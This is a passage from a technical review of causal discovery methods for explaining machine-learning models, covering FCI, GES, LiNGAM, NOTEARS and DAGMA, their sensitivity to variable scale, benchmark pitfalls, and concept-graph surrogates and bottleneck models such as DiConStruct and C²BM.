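| Positive | 59.80 | 57.99 | 40.67 | 1.11 | 55.5 |
| Neutral | 32.27 | 32.69 | 32.43 | 10.27 | 47.0 |
| Negative | 31.79 | 34.14 | 13.02 | 0.00 | 33.2 |
| Ambiguous | 3.48 | 6.60 | 8.31 | 0.00 | 19.6 |

Robeer and colleagues call the scores high for the four-way output and for most of the "positive", "neutral" and "negative" rows. But only three of their 16 single-class scores beat the rule that ignores the comment. If the score for all four classes is an average weighted by class size, always answering "positive" would score 21.3, almost exactly the same as the fairness concepts.

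A low F1 does not prove that the concepts are uninformative either. The forest predicts "yes" only when it estimates that "yes" is more likely than not. Suppose the model labelled 30 per cent of comments with male words as negative and 20 per cent of the others. The forest would always predict "not negative" and score zero, despite the gap of ten percentage points. Robeer and colleagues infer from the low fairness scores that indicators of protected attributes barely affect the model, but this example shows that the inference does not follow. The scores for "ambiguous" are another sign of the problem, since they fall from 8.31 to 3.48 when the forest receives more concepts, even though adding concepts cannot reduce the information available.

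The F1 score also doesn't measure whether the arrows are correct. The forest uses the list of concepts but not the graph, so reversing or deleting every edge would leave the score unchanged. The score could help an auditor notice that the list is too limited to explain the output, which is how Robeer and colleagues interpret the scores for "ambiguous".

### What the stability score measures

For the last step, they learn five more graphs from random samples of 80 per cent of the comments. They ignore the directions of the edges and keep each connection that appears in most of the five. They then count the connections that they would have to add to or delete from the original graph to match this majority graph. With n variables, the score is

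1 − (number of changes) / (n(n − 1)/2).

The mean over the 20 graphs was 0.988, and Robeer and colleagues conclude that the method is very stable. However, the denominator counts every pair of variables, including the many that neither graph connects, so an algorithm that always returned a graph with no connections would score 1.00. With 24 concepts and the output, there are 25 × 24/2 = 300 pairs, so a score of 0.98 allows about six changes, equal to a fifth of the connections in a graph with 30.

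The fairness concepts score 1.00 for the "negative" and "ambiguous" outputs, where their F1 is 0.00. These results are compatible, since the graph for a model that ignores gendered words should consistently leave them unconnected to its output. But a test too weak to detect a real effect would produce the same graph and score.

Ignoring the directions matters more, because the score stays the same even if a concept changes from a cause of the output to a non-cause. Valence is a cause of the "positive" output in one graph, but in the graph of all 24 concepts it has a ↔ connection with the four-way output, which means it is not a cause. The two graphs cannot both be right, because any change in valence that moves a comment into or out of "positive" also changes the four-way output. Adding concepts to the search should not affect this, because the marks cover both direct and indirect causation.

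Emojis show a similar conflict, sharing a hidden cause with "positive" in the smaller graph but having no connection to anything in the larger one. The two graphs have stability scores of 0.99 and 0.98. (Dominance changed from ↔ to →, which is possible in principle, since it might affect only the choice among the other three sentiments.)

At least one arrow is also more definite than the tests support. The graph of text properties shows the number of sentences as a cause of the "neutral" output. The number of sentences has o–o connections with three other measures of length and complexity, none of which is connected to the output. This is the same structure as colour o–o pattern o→ Ŷ in the bird example, so FCI should have marked the number of sentences as only a possible cause. The software may have turned the ban on arrows out of the output into a definite arrow into it.

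### Graphs of the true label

Some work on explaining models with causal discovery leaves the model out of the graph. In *Causal Discovery for Explainable AI*, Salgado, Kendall and Ceberio (2026) ran FCI on data about 891 Titanic passengers. The outcome in their graph is whether the passenger survived, not what a model predicted. In a later paper, Salgado and colleagues added data on 768 patients and again used the recorded outcome, in this case the diagnosis of diabetes.

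These graphs describe the world, not a model's behaviour. The search uses no model predictions, so the graphs would be the same whether an audited model relied on passenger class, relied on the fare or ignored both. Both papers support their graphs by comparing them with models trained on the same data. In the January paper, a decision tree with 82 per cent accuracy and a SHAP analysis of a random forest with 84 per cent accuracy both picked out sex, class and age, as the graph did. This agreement is weak evidence of causation, since all three methods use the same associations with survival.

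The two papers also merge their pairs of graphs differently, although both call the rule majority voting. The January paper keeps an edge if it appears in either graph and leaves it undirected if the directions conflict. The later paper deletes edges whose directions conflict. With only two graphs to merge, this choice can affect whether an edge appears in the result.

The later paper then turns the graph into arguments for and against each outcome. A positive correlation between two connected features counts as support and a negative one as an attack, and the method looks for sets of features that can defend themselves against outside attacks. For the Titanic, one set combines being female and travelling first class with survival, and another combines being male and travelling third class with death. Both sets include being under six and a half years old, so the explanation does not show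 how age affected survival. Salgado and colleagues describe the results as plausible hypotheses and say that stronger claims would require interventions or data with known causes.

*Causal Humility* (2026) shows how much such a graph can depend on the search algorithm. It compares PC, FCI and GES (which scores whole graphs) on census records, with recorded salary as the outcome. The three algorithms disagreed about the number of edges, their directions and the paths from protected attributes to salary. Among race, sex, age and marital status, FCI found a fully directed path to salary only from marital status, while GES returned a much sparser graph. An auditor could therefore reach different conclusions about discrimination from the same records, depending on the algorithm.

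### Language models

Most applications to large language models also make deliberate changes to the input, because text is easier to edit than images. In an early example, Ji, Ma and colleagues (2023), in *Benchmarking and Explaining Large Language Model-based Code Generation*, related features of a prompt to properties of the code that GPT-Neo, GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 wrote. They had a language model rephrase each programming problem, for example to make it longer or more formal, and learned a graph from the resulting prompts and programs.

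Their pilot study shows why such edits need a control. Shortening the problem raised the share of identical programs among repeated answers by 5.3 percentage points, but rephrasing it without any style instruction raised the share by 2.9 points. Rephrasing alone may therefore account for more than half of the apparent effect of shortening.

Nussbaum-Hoffer, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Explainability with Counterfactual Chains and Causal Graphs*, put the model's own prediction in the graph, as Sani and colleagues did. They studied Gemini-2-Flash, Qwen3-14B and gpt-OSS-20b on three tasks: diagnosing invented patients, classifying film reviews and judging other models' answers. Their method has four steps:

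1. The model predicts a class for each text.
2. The same model proposes concepts that distinguish its predicted classes, and labels each text with the classes that each concept supports. A headache, for example, might support migraine and sinusitis but not influenza.
3. The model rewrites each text repeatedly, changing one concept at a time. The method keeps a new version only if the intended concept changed and at most one or two others did.
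4. A search algorithm that allows cycles learns a graph from the expanded data, under the output constraint.

Rewriting the texts adds examples of rare combinations of concept values, whose scarcity weakens tests on purely observational data. With ten concepts, each original text can produce up to 110 new ones. Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues report that the added texts improved the search, and that each variable's direct causes in the graph predicted it better than other sets of concepts did. The three models used similar concepts on the structured, synthetic tasks but different ones on natural text.

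Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues interpret the graph as showing how the model reasons from text to concepts to prediction, but the data support only a weaker interpretation. The model labels the concepts and predicts the class in response to separate prompts, so both are outputs it computes from the same text. Changing the recorded label for "headache" would not change the prediction. The labels also include which diagnoses a concept supports, so asking the model for them is close to asking for the prediction again. Concepts labelled this way could predict the output well even if the model had not used them to reach it.

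Other researchers look for concepts inside the model. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) learned a graph over internal features of GPT-2 Medium, a small, older language model. Changing features chosen using the graph had larger effects on later features than changing features chosen at random, with a score of 5.65 against 1.03. This method requires access to the model's internal activations, which an auditor with only a file of predictions does not have. An algorithm, rather than a person, also defines the features, so someone still has to work out what each one represents.

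## Methods that return a single directed graph

FCI leaves a circle on an edge where the test results do not determine its direction, but an auditor who wants to calculate the effect of changing a concept needs a graph with every edge directed. Three families of methods can supply one. Greedy equivalence search (GES) scores graphs by how well they fit the data, LiNGAM infers directions from the shape of the noise distribution, and NOTEARS and DAGMA treat the search as a continuous optimisation problem. Each needs an extra assumption or outside knowledge to choose between Markov equivalent graphs. In their standard forms, they all assume there are no hidden common causes.

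### Greedy equivalence search

A common score for GES is the Bayesian information criterion,

score = log L − (k/2) log n,

where L is the highest likelihood that the graph can give the data, k is the number of parameters and n is the number of inputs. Adding an arrow can never lower L, so the second term charges for each extra parameter. GES starts with no connections and keeps adding the one that raises the score most. When no addition helps, it deletes connections in the same way.

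In the invented set of 1,000 bird photographs, connecting pattern to the output raises log L by about 368 and the penalty by 3.5, so GES adds the connection. An arrow from colour to the output would then add two parameters, raising the penalty by 6.9 without improving the fit.

The graphs colour → pattern → Ŷ and colour ← pattern → Ŷ are Markov equivalent and have the same number of parameters, so their scores are equal. GES therefore returns an equivalence class, and someone has to choose directions for its undirected edges to get a single directed graph.

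De Felice and colleagues complete the graph with a language model that can look up relevant documents. They ask it about each undirected connection ten times and take the most frequent answer, which may be a direction or that the connection is spurious. Repeating the question reduces the effect of random variation but doesn't correct a mistake the model makes every time. Answers about separate connections can also conflict with the data when combined. If GES returns A – B – C, the answers A → B and C → B create a collider that GES ruled out based on the data.

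Deleting a connection is harder to justify. If there are no hidden common causes, a dependence between two concepts that the other concepts cannot explain must come from direct causation. If neither concept causes the other, as the language model indicated, then the search was probably wrong to assume that there are no hidden common causes.

GES suits yes-or-no labels and class outputs because its likelihood can treat every variable as categorical. For numerical outputs, the usual likelihood assumes linear effects and normally distributed noise. If the listed concepts determine a numerical output exactly through a linear formula, the leftover variance is zero and the likelihood is infinite, so the score cannot distinguish between sets of causes that each fit perfectly.

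### LiNGAM

LiNGAM (linear non-Gaussian acyclic model) assumes that each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus independent noise that is not normally distributed.

Suppose two concept scores satisfy B = A + e, where A and e are independent and each equals 1 or −1 with equal probability. Regressing B on A leaves the residual e, which is 1 or −1 equally often whatever A is. Regressing A on B gives the coefficient Cov(A, B)/Var(B) = 1/2 and leaves the residual r = A − B/2.

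| A | e | B | r |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| −1 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | −2 | 0 |

The residual r and B are uncorrelated but not independent, because r is always zero when B is 2 or −2 and never zero when B is 0. LiNGAM chooses A → B because only that direction leaves a residual that is independent of the supposed cause.

The argument works for any linear effect. If B = bA + e, then r and B are both weighted sums of A and e. By the Darmois-Skitovich theorem, two such sums can be independent only if A and e are both normally distributed. In that case both directions fit equally well and LiNGAM cannot choose between them.

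With more variables, a version called DirectLiNGAM looks for a variable that is independent of the residuals left when it is used to predict each of the others. It puts that variable first in the causal order, subtracts its influence from the others and repeats the search on them.

Yes-or-no labels do not fit these assumptions. If A and B are both 0 or 1 and B = bA + e, the noise e must be 0 or 1 when A = 0, but −b or 1 − b when A = 1. The noise therefore depends on A unless b is zero or A determines B. In the bird example, swapping colour and pattern also leaves the table of counts unchanged, so these two columns contain no information about direction, but LiNGAM will still return an arrow.

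The method is better suited to continuous concept scores, such as the average valence of the words in a comment. If the model reports a probability p, its logit, log(p/(1 − p)), is a more natural output than p itself, because a probability cannot keep rising by a fixed amount. A class label is the least suitable output. The original version, ICA-LiNGAM, also has a problem when the concepts determine the output exactly, because it needs as many independent sources of noise as there are variables.

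### NOTEARS and DAGMA

The seven X-ray findings and the output can form about 784 billion different DAGs. Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, avoid searching through them one at a time. Their method, NOTEARS, uses a matrix W in which the entry wᵢⱼ is the strength of the arrow from variable i to variable j. If D is the data, with n rows and d columns, NOTEARS minimises

(1/2n)‖D − DW‖² + λ‖W‖₁

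subject to tr(exp(W∘W)) − d = 0.

The first term is the squared error from predicting each variable from its direct causes. The second adds up the absolute values of the weights, which pushes weak ones towards zero. The constraint holds exactly when the graph has no cycles.

In the constraint, W∘W is the matrix of squared weights. Each diagonal entry of its k-th power sums the products of squared weights along all k-step routes from a node back to itself. The matrix exponential adds up these powers, dividing each by k!, and the trace sums the diagonal. The k = 0 term contributes d, so subtracting d leaves only the contribution from cycles. Squaring the weights prevents positive and negative products from cancelling.

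For two variables with weight a in one direction and b in the other, the constraint becomes 2cosh(ab) − 2 = 0. The left side is 1.09 when a = b = 1, falls to 0.01 when a = 1 and b = 0.1, and is zero only if a or b is zero. Because the left side changes smoothly, a standard optimiser can penalise cycles more and more heavily until they disappear. NOTEARS then deletes any remaining weight below a threshold, usually 0.3.

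DAGMA, from 2022, uses a different constraint. Yi, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, give it as

−log det(sI − W∘W) + d log s = 0, with s > 0.

For two variables, the new constraint is −log(1 − a²b²/s²) = 0, which again requires a or b to be zero. This constraint makes the optimisation easier, but the linear version still chooses directions by squared error, so its assumptions about the data are the same.

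The squared error is guaranteed to favour the true graph in large samples if the noise in every variable has the same variance. Under this assumption, NOTEARS does not need causal faithfulness, so effects that cancel, as in the lender's model, are not a problem in principle. Zheng and colleagues suggest logistic regression for yes-or-no variables and note that their approach works with any smooth measure of error. *DiConStruct* (Moreira, Bono and colleagues, 2024) applied NOTEARS, ICA-LiNGAM and PC to yes-or-no concepts and a model's score, with the output constraint.

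Under the output constraint, no arrow leaves Ŷ, so no arrow into Ŷ can be part of a cycle. The best weights into Ŷ therefore do not depend on the rest of the graph, and they are the coefficients from an ordinary penalised regression of the output on all the concepts. NOTEARS adds to that regression only the arrows between concepts, which are the most sensitive to the scale of the data.

### How a change of units reverses an arrow

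*Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) shows that with two variables, squared error always favours an arrow from the lower-variance variable to the higher-variance one. The total error for A → B is the variance of A plus the variance left in B after predicting it from A.

Suppose longer reviews mention more product features. Let A be a review's length in hundreds of words and B the number of features it mentions, each minus its average. Suppose also that B = A + e, where A and e are independent and each has variance 1. If we measure length in tens of words instead, A becomes ten times as large and its variance becomes 100. Standardising divides each variable by its standard deviation.

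| Scale | Error for length → features | Error for features → length | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of words | 1 + 1 = 2 | 2 + 0.5 = 2.5 | length → features |
| Tens of words | 100 + 1 = 101 | 2 + 50 = 52 | features → length |
| Standardised | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | 1 + 0.5 = 1.5 | tie |

The reviews are the same in every row. The arrow reverses once we multiply length by more than √2, or about 1.41.

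Kaiser and Sipos (2021), in *Unsuitability of NOTEARS for Causal Graph Discovery*, found the same effect with four variables and 1,000 observations. NOTEARS came close to the true graph on the original data but reversed an arrow after standardisation, while LiNGAM found the correct graph both times. When they repeatedly increased the scale of one variable, it went from having arrows pointing out of it to having arrows pointing into it. They conclude that NOTEARS is unsuitable for finding causes in real data. Seng, Zečević and colleagues (2022), in *Tearing Apart NOTEARS*, add proofs for more than two variables and show that someone who can rescale only some of the variables can still control the resulting graph.

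The output constraint prevents edges at Ŷ from being reversed, whatever the units, but edges between concepts can still be reversed. If the model responds only to length, the reversed graph would contain features → length → Ŷ and wrongly predict that mentioning more features makes the output "helpful" more often.

The threshold can still remove an arrow into Ŷ. Suppose each extra hundred words raises the logit by 0.5. If length is measured in hundreds of words, the arrow has a weight of 0.5, and NOTEARS keeps it at a threshold of 0.3. If length is measured in tens of words, the same effect has a weight of 0.05, and NOTEARS deletes it. Likewise, if the output is a probability, a yes-or-no concept that raises it by 20 percentage points has a weight of 0.2, which is also below the threshold.

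Yes-or-no labels have no units, but their variances differ. A label that is 1 for a share p of inputs has variance p(1 − p). This is about 0.05 for a finding present in 5 per cent of X-rays and 0.24 for one present in 40 per cent. If these are the only two variables, a method that chooses the graph by least squares will point the arrow from the rarer finding to the more common one, regardless of which causes the other.

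### Why simulations hid the problem

NOTEARS did very well in its early tests, which used simulated data. These simulations typically gave each variable a similar amount of noise and drew each arrow's weight from between 0.5 and 2 or between −2 and −0.5, so the average squared weight was 1.75. In a chain of variables whose noise has variance 1, the average variance grows from 1 to 2.75, 5.8, 11.2 and 20.6 over the first five variables, so sorting them by variance often recovers the causal order.

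Reisach and colleagues measured this pattern with *varsortability*, the share of directed paths that end at a variable with a higher variance than the one they start from. A value of 0.5 means variance gives no information about the order. The average was above 0.94 in their linear simulations, but 0.57 in a real protein-signalling dataset.

They then built a deliberately simple method, *sortnregress*, which sorts the variables by variance and regresses each one on those before it. It matched NOTEARS on the simulated data. After standardisation, *sortnregress* could do no better than a random order, and NOTEARS also became much worse. The early results are therefore a poor guide to performance on data whose scales are arbitrary, as they usually are for concepts.

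Ng, Huang and Zhang (2023), in *Structure Learning with Continuous Optimization*, dispute this explanation. They give a three-variable example in which varsortability is perfect but NOTEARS reverses an arrow. The noise variances are 0.5, 1 and 0.5, so the true graph has a total error of 2, while the graph with the reversed arrow has a total error of 1.92. NOTEARS returned the wrong graph in all 100 simulations, each with a million samples.

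They attribute the failure after standardisation to unequal noise. Dividing variables by different standard deviations also divides their noise by different amounts. In simulations with 50 variables and an average of four neighbours each, the largest noise variance after standardisation was about 2,079 times the smallest. This better explains why the guarantee fails, but an auditor has the same problem under either explanation, because the result depends on a scale that nobody can justify.

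Allowing unequal noise does not solve the problem in practice. Ng and colleagues tested a version of GOLEM, a method related to NOTEARS, that allows it. On graphs with 50 variables and about 50 arrows, this version averaged 120 errors with a million samples, compared with 1.6 for PC and 0.6 for a fast version of GES. A graph with no arrows would have about 50 errors. DAGMA with the same change made more than 70 errors in a similar test. Ng and colleagues suspect that the optimiser stops at a solution that is better than nearby ones but far from the best.

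They also found that the usual threshold of 0.3 can give an unfair advantage in tests where no true weight is below 0.5. When they included weaker arrows, the threshold removed many true arrows, even with a million samples.

### Better benchmarks

Standardising simulated data before a test removes the differences in variance, but how predictable each variable is can still give clues to the causal order. In the chain above, noise makes up 36 per cent of the second variable's average variance but only 5 per cent of the fifth's. Standardisation doesn't change these shares, so later variables remain easier to predict from the others. *R²-sortability* measures how closely this predictability follows the causal order.

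Ormaniec, Sussex and colleagues (*Standardizing Structural Causal Models*, 2024) therefore standardise each variable as they generate it, before it influences the next. The noise then has the same relative importance throughout a chain. They prove that, in linear models whose connections form no loops even when direction is ignored, knowing the range of the simulated weights no longer helps to distinguish Markov equivalent graphs. It sometimes does help if the variables are standardised only after all the data have been generated.

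Herman, Wahl and colleagues (2025), in *Unitless Unrestricted Markov-Consistent SCM Generation*, report that this correction can go too far in dense graphs, where it tends to make later variables *harder* to predict from the others. They argue that a mild tendency in this direction is natural and propose another way to draw the weights. They also point to two real time-series datasets with known causes, one on river flow and one from a laboratory device, that lie at opposite extremes on both measures of sortability. An auditor therefore cannot assume that concept data will follow either pattern.

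### Comparisons when assumptions fail

Yi and colleagues tested 12 algorithms in more than 70,000 runs, under eight violations of the algorithms' assumptions. The table gives the average number of arrows one would have to add, delete or reverse to reach the true graph. The data are linear, and the true graph has ten variables and about 20 arrows, so a graph with no arrows would score about 20.

| Method | Basic data | Hidden common causes | Measurement error | Standardised |
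|---|---|---|---|---|
| PC | 12.4 | 18.1 | 19.4 | 12.4 |
| GES | 13.8 | 25.9 | 20.2 | 13.8 |
| DirectLiNGAM | 19.6 | 20.4 | 17.6 | 21.8 |
| NOTEARS | 1.5 | 8.5 | 12.5 | 18.0 |
| DAGMA | 1.2 | 8.4 | 12.6 | 17.9 |
| Sorting by variance | 11.2 | 17.6 | 19.6 | 30.7 |

Yi and colleagues conclude that continuous methods are robust to common violations except changes of scale. For concept data, this exception is more important than the general finding. The basic data have equal noise variances, as NOTEARS requires, and the tests with hidden causes and measurement error did not standardise the variables. The scores of 8.5 and 12.5 therefore do not show how well NOTEARS would perform under those conditions if the variables had an arbitrary scale. The noise is also normally distributed, so even the basic data violate LiNGAM's main assumption.

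Another measure counts the pairs of variables for which the learned graph gives the wrong effect of an intervention. Standardising the data raised NOTEARS's count from 1.8 to 60.5, close to the 64.0 for random graphs. GES stayed at 32.0 and PC at 40.9, but Yi and colleagues counted every connection these two left undirected as correctly directed. They also used the true graph, which an auditor does not have, to choose the best settings for each dataset.

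Changing the measure of error may help. Yi and colleagues cite work from 2024 in which a suitable measure makes linear continuous methods insensitive to scale. In their own tests of non-linear versions, standardisation raised the errors of a neural-network version of NOTEARS from 12.4 to 16.1 but lowered those of another method, GraN-DAG, from 12.7 to 10.0. These simulations used continuous variables, so they are a poor guide to how these methods perform on yes-or-no labels.

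Average error counts also don't show which arrows are wrong. In Sani and colleagues' simulation with shapes, for example, horizontal bars are the missing concept. Among images with a vertical bar and no triangle, the output is 1 for 67 per cent of those without a circle and 52 per cent of those with one. A method that excludes hidden common causes and forbids arrows out of the output can account for this gap only with an arrow from circles to the output.

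The same reasoning applies to triangles. With enough data, the best-scoring graph for GES under the output constraint has arrows into Ŷ from all three recorded concepts, although only vertical bars, of these, affect the output. FCI avoided both errors when given the same concepts. Ng and colleagues note extensions of continuous methods that allow for hidden common causes, but the correct result for triangles is then a two-headed arrow, which a single DAG cannot contain.

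## Using a learned graph in surrogate explainers and concept bottleneck models

Once every edge in a graph has a direction, a network can compute its predictions by following the arrows. Some researchers build a surrogate this way, which is a second model trained to imitate the one under study. Others build the graph into the predictive model itself, so that it needs no separate explainer. Both approaches let users trace how concepts lead to the output. The models also predict well, but their accuracy is very weak evidence that the arrows are correct.

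### DiConStruct

Moreira and colleagues, most of whom work at the fraud-detection company Feedzai, designed a surrogate called DiConStruct for models that output a score between 0 and 1. It works as follows:

1. The analyst supplies a DAG over the concepts and the score. Experts can draw it, or PC, ICA-LiNGAM or NOTEARS can learn it under the output constraint.
2. A neural network reads the input x and produces one number uₖ for each concept. These *exogenous variables* represent whatever the other concepts in the graph do not explain.
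3. Each concept's predicted probability ĉₖ depends on uₖ and on the concept's direct causes: logit(ĉₖ) = bₖ + logit(uₖ) + Σ wⱼₖ logit(ĉⱼ). The sum runs over the direct causes, bₖ is a constant and wⱼₖ is the strength of an arrow. The predicted score has the same form without the u term.
4. Training pushes the predicted concepts towards their labels, the predicted score towards the black box's score, and the exogenous variables towards independence.

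For the independence objective, a second network learns to distinguish real sets of exogenous variables from sets whose values come from different inputs, while the first network learns to make the two kinds of set indistinguishable. Moreira and colleagues want the exogenous variables to be independent because dependence between them would suggest an unrecorded cause.

To explain one prediction, DiConStruct keeps the exogenous variables it found for that input, sets a concept to present or absent, and recomputes the score. The change in the score is the concept's effect. Moreira and colleagues call this a total effect, but they hold all the other predicted concepts fixed, so it includes only the effect along the direct arrow from the concept to the score.

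The difference can be large. Suppose a graph of product reviews contains price → length → output, with logit(length) = 0.5 × logit(price) and logit(output) = logit(length). Raising the price logit from −2 to 2 raises the length logit from −1 to 1 and the output from 27 to 73 per cent. With length held fixed, the output doesn't change, and DiConStruct would give price an effect of zero. The arrows between concepts therefore appear in the graph but don't affect this calculation.

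In the *global* version, the arrow strengths are the same for every input. In the *local* version, a network computes new strengths for each input and can use the black box's score to do so. The local version can therefore imitate the black box easily, whatever the graph is. For example, suppose only one concept is relevant and its logit is 1 for each of two birds. If the black box's score logits for the birds are 2 and −2, strengths of 2 and −2 reproduce both scores exactly.

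### Learned graphs against the trivial graph

Moreira and colleagues tested DiConStruct on three black-box models. One was a network that detects warblers in public bird photographs. Its explainers used seven concepts chosen for their correlation with the network's score. The other two, a neural network and a set of decision trees, detect fraud in an online retailer's transactions. Their explainers used six concepts, such as "suspicious device". For each model, the researchers combined four versions of the explainer (global or local, with or without the independence objective) with four graphs, for 48 experiments in total. In each experiment, they trained 50 explainers with different settings.

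Causal discovery produced three of the graphs. The fourth was a trivial graph in which every concept points directly to the output and no arrows connect the concepts. The table gives fidelity on test data for the versions without the independence objective. A fidelity of 94 per cent means the surrogate's score differed from the black box's by 6 percentage points on average.

| Black box and version | PC | ICA-LiNGAM | NOTEARS | Trivial graph |
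|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds, global | 92.8 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 93.8 |
| Birds, local | 98.4 | 98.8 | 98.7 | 98.6 |
| Fraud network, global | 96.1 | 96.4 | 96.6 | 96.4 |
| Fraud network, local | 99.3 | 99.4 | 99.1 | 99.4 |
| Fraud trees, global | 92.5 | 92.0 | 92.2 | 92.2 |
| Fraud trees, local | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.4 | 99.5 |

No learned graph clearly beats the trivial one, which is within one standard deviation of the best learned graph in all 12 combinations of black box and version. The trivial graph comes first in two of the 12, and would be expected to come first in three if all four graphs were equally good. The choice between the global and local versions matters far more than the choice of graph. Moreira and colleagues attribute the local version's advantage to its use of the black box's score. On the birds, the local version even beats a plain network trained only to imitate that score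 (96.3 per cent).

With the independence objective switched on, the trivial graph, which has no arrows between concepts, predicted the bird concepts slightly more accurately than the learned graphs did (75.9 per cent against 75.0 to 75.4). The objective should have penalised the trivial graph, in which each predicted concept depends only on its own exogenous variable. If those variables were independent, the predicted colours of a bird's nape and back would be independent too, but on real birds these colours often match. The objective was probably too weak to test the graph.

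These results undermine a procedure that Moreira and colleagues recommend to experts, who draw a graph, train the explainer on it, and accept it if fidelity is close to 100 per cent, the concept predictions are good and the exogenous variables are independent. A graph with no arrows between concepts meets the first two conditions as well as a learned graph does, so an expert who followed the procedure could keep almost any first draft.

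### Concept bottleneck models

A surrogate's outputs can differ from those of the model it approximates. A concept bottleneck model, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, avoids this problem because it computes its output from its predicted concepts. Its simple final stage, the decoder, shows how the output depends on those concepts.

The design also lets people correct the model, which the literature calls an intervention. If the model overlooks fluid in an X-ray, a radiologist can set the predicted concept to "present" and the decoder will recompute the diagnosis. In a standard model, an intervention changes only the corrected concept and the output. Chen and Zhao (2026), in *Causal Neural Probabilistic Circuits*, object that if a patient turns out to smoke, the predicted probability of lung cancer should also rise. A graph between the concepts can use a correction to one concept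 to update related ones.

When the radiologist corrects a concept, though, she reports what was already true and changes nothing about the patient, so the correction is not an intervention in the causal sense. Suppose that 30 per cent of patients smoke, and that 10 per cent of smokers and 1 per cent of non-smokers have lung cancer. Learning that a patient has cancer raises the probability that she smokes to 0.03/(0.03 + 0.007), or 81 per cent, whereas giving her cancer would leave it at 30 per cent. A model that passes corrections only along the graph's arrows will use the 30 per cent figure, ignoring the evidence that the cancer provides about smoking. A model of associations between concepts may therefore handle corrections better than a causal graph.

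### Models that compute along a graph

Dominici and colleagues presented Causal Concept Graph Models at ICLR 2025. These models can learn a graph during training or use one that the designer supplies. According to *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (Kalampalikis, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), the models represent each concept as a list of numbers and learn relationships between the concepts and copies of them. The output then depends on the concepts that the graph connects to it.

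Researchers disagree about whether a graph learned this way is causal. De Felice and colleagues, two of whom also worked on Causal Concept Graph Models, write that those models capture only associations.

Kalampalikis and colleagues compared models given a graph with models that learned one, using small pictures of clothing with 11 concepts and photographs of faces with seven. On the clothing, the models given a graph classified 90.3 per cent of pictures correctly, while those that learned one averaged 67.9 per cent and varied widely between runs. On the faces, the two kinds of model were nearly equal, at 81.5 and 81.7 per cent. The poor result on clothing may reflect the difficulty of learning a graph and a classifier together, so it doesn't show which of the learned arrows were wrong. Neither kind of model could handle the 112 concepts of the bird data in reasonable time.

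Kalampalikis and colleagues propose CREAM (Concept Reasoning Model), which usually takes its graph from the designer, although they also give an example that uses causal discovery. CREAM enforces the graph by removing connections inside the network. Each concept receives information only from its own part of the internal representation and from the parts that belong to its parents in the graph. Each output class receives information only from the concepts that point to it. CREAM allows two-way connections between concepts that merely correlate, and Kalampalikis and colleagues say that they make no causal assumptions.

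An optional side channel gives each class information from the image that no concept carries. Training switches the channel off at random to keep the model from relying on it too much. Kalampalikis and colleagues measure the share of predictive power that comes from the concepts and recommend keeping it above one half. Even then, the graph may leave a large part of the prediction unexplained.

Chen and Zhao assume that the graph is given and that there are no hidden common causes. Their model turns the graph into a circuit of sums and products that calculates exactly how an intervention on one concept changes the probabilities of the others. It then combines these probabilities with a neural network's predictions for each image. They report that the model uses corrections more efficiently than five other models, especially on images unlike the training data. Only the calculation is exact,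 so the probabilities can still be wrong if the graph is wrong.

### C²BM and its graph

De Felice and colleagues' causally reliable concept bottleneck model (C²BM) is the main attempt to build a bottleneck model on a learned graph of the world. The graph search uses recorded concepts and the true label, not a trained network's output.

For each connection that GES leaves undirected, a language model writes search queries, and the program retrieves ten web pages and ten scientific abstracts. It cuts them into overlapping passages and gives the language model the five that best match the question. The language model must then decide whether changing the first concept changes the second, changing the second changes the first, or neither affects the other.

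The finished model computes its output along the graph. An encoder produces a list of numbers for each concept from the image. Concepts with no parents come directly from these lists. Every other concept is a weighted sum of its parents, as in

breathlessness = θ₁ × bronchitis + θ₂ × (tuberculosis or cancer),

followed by a function that turns the sum into a probability. The weights θ are not fixed. For each image, a further network computes them from the child concept's list of numbers.

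De Felice and colleagues tested the graph search on five published networks with known arrows: Asia (lung disease), Sachs (signalling proteins), Insurance (car insurance), Alarm (patient monitoring) and Hailfinder (hailstorms). They generated 10,000 records from each network. The table gives the number of wrong edges.

| | Asia | Sachs | Insurance | Alarm | Hailfinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True arrows | 8 | 17 | 52 | 46 | 66 |
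| Standard bottleneck graph | 11 | 23 | 74 | 78 | 117 |
| Language model alone | 13 | 20 | 351 | 543 | 107 |
| GES alone | 3 | 17 | 19 | 13 | 22 |
| GES, then language model with retrieval | 1 | 7 | 18 | 10 | 22 |

Most of the improvement over the standard graph comes from GES. The language model helps a lot on Sachs, a little on three of the others and not at all on Hailfinder. The test conditions are favourable because the records contain no labelling errors or hidden common causes. With only 1,000 records, the full procedure made 44 errors on Hailfinder instead of 22.

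The Sachs result also shows that the language model's main mistake was dismissing real causal relationships as spurious. De Felice and colleagues' measure of distance from the true graph adds 1/5 for each true arrow left undirected, 1/4 for each one deleted and 1/3 for each one reversed. GES alone scored 3.4, or 17 × 1/5, so it found every connection but no directions. After the language model's answers, the score was 1.83 with seven errors, which is possible only if one arrow was reversed and six were deleted. The language model therefore directed the other ten arrows correctly.

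### Do language models just remember the answers?

All five test networks date from between 1988 and 2005, and their graphs are in a public repository, so they may have been in a language model's training data. If the model memorized the arrows, its success on these networks is a poor guide to its performance on concepts that nobody has graphed before.

Retrieval adds to the worry. For Sachs, De Felice and colleagues supplied documents from their own files because some material, such as the Sachs paper, was not accessible online. If those files included the paper, the retrieved passages may have contained the arrows the language model had to find. The procedure made seven errors with the documents and 12 without them. In a separate comparison, GPT-5, the newest language model tested, averaged three errors on Sachs, compared with 8.5 for GPT-4o. Better memory, better knowledge of biology or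 better use of the documents could each explain the difference.

Without documents, the language model deleted 11 of the 17 true arrows in Sachs and reversed another, by the same arithmetic as before. De Felice and colleagues suspect that its training data contained too little about these proteins. These errors are evidence against simple recitation, but they are not conclusive, because a model that fails a question about two proteins might still be able to list the whole network if asked for it by name.

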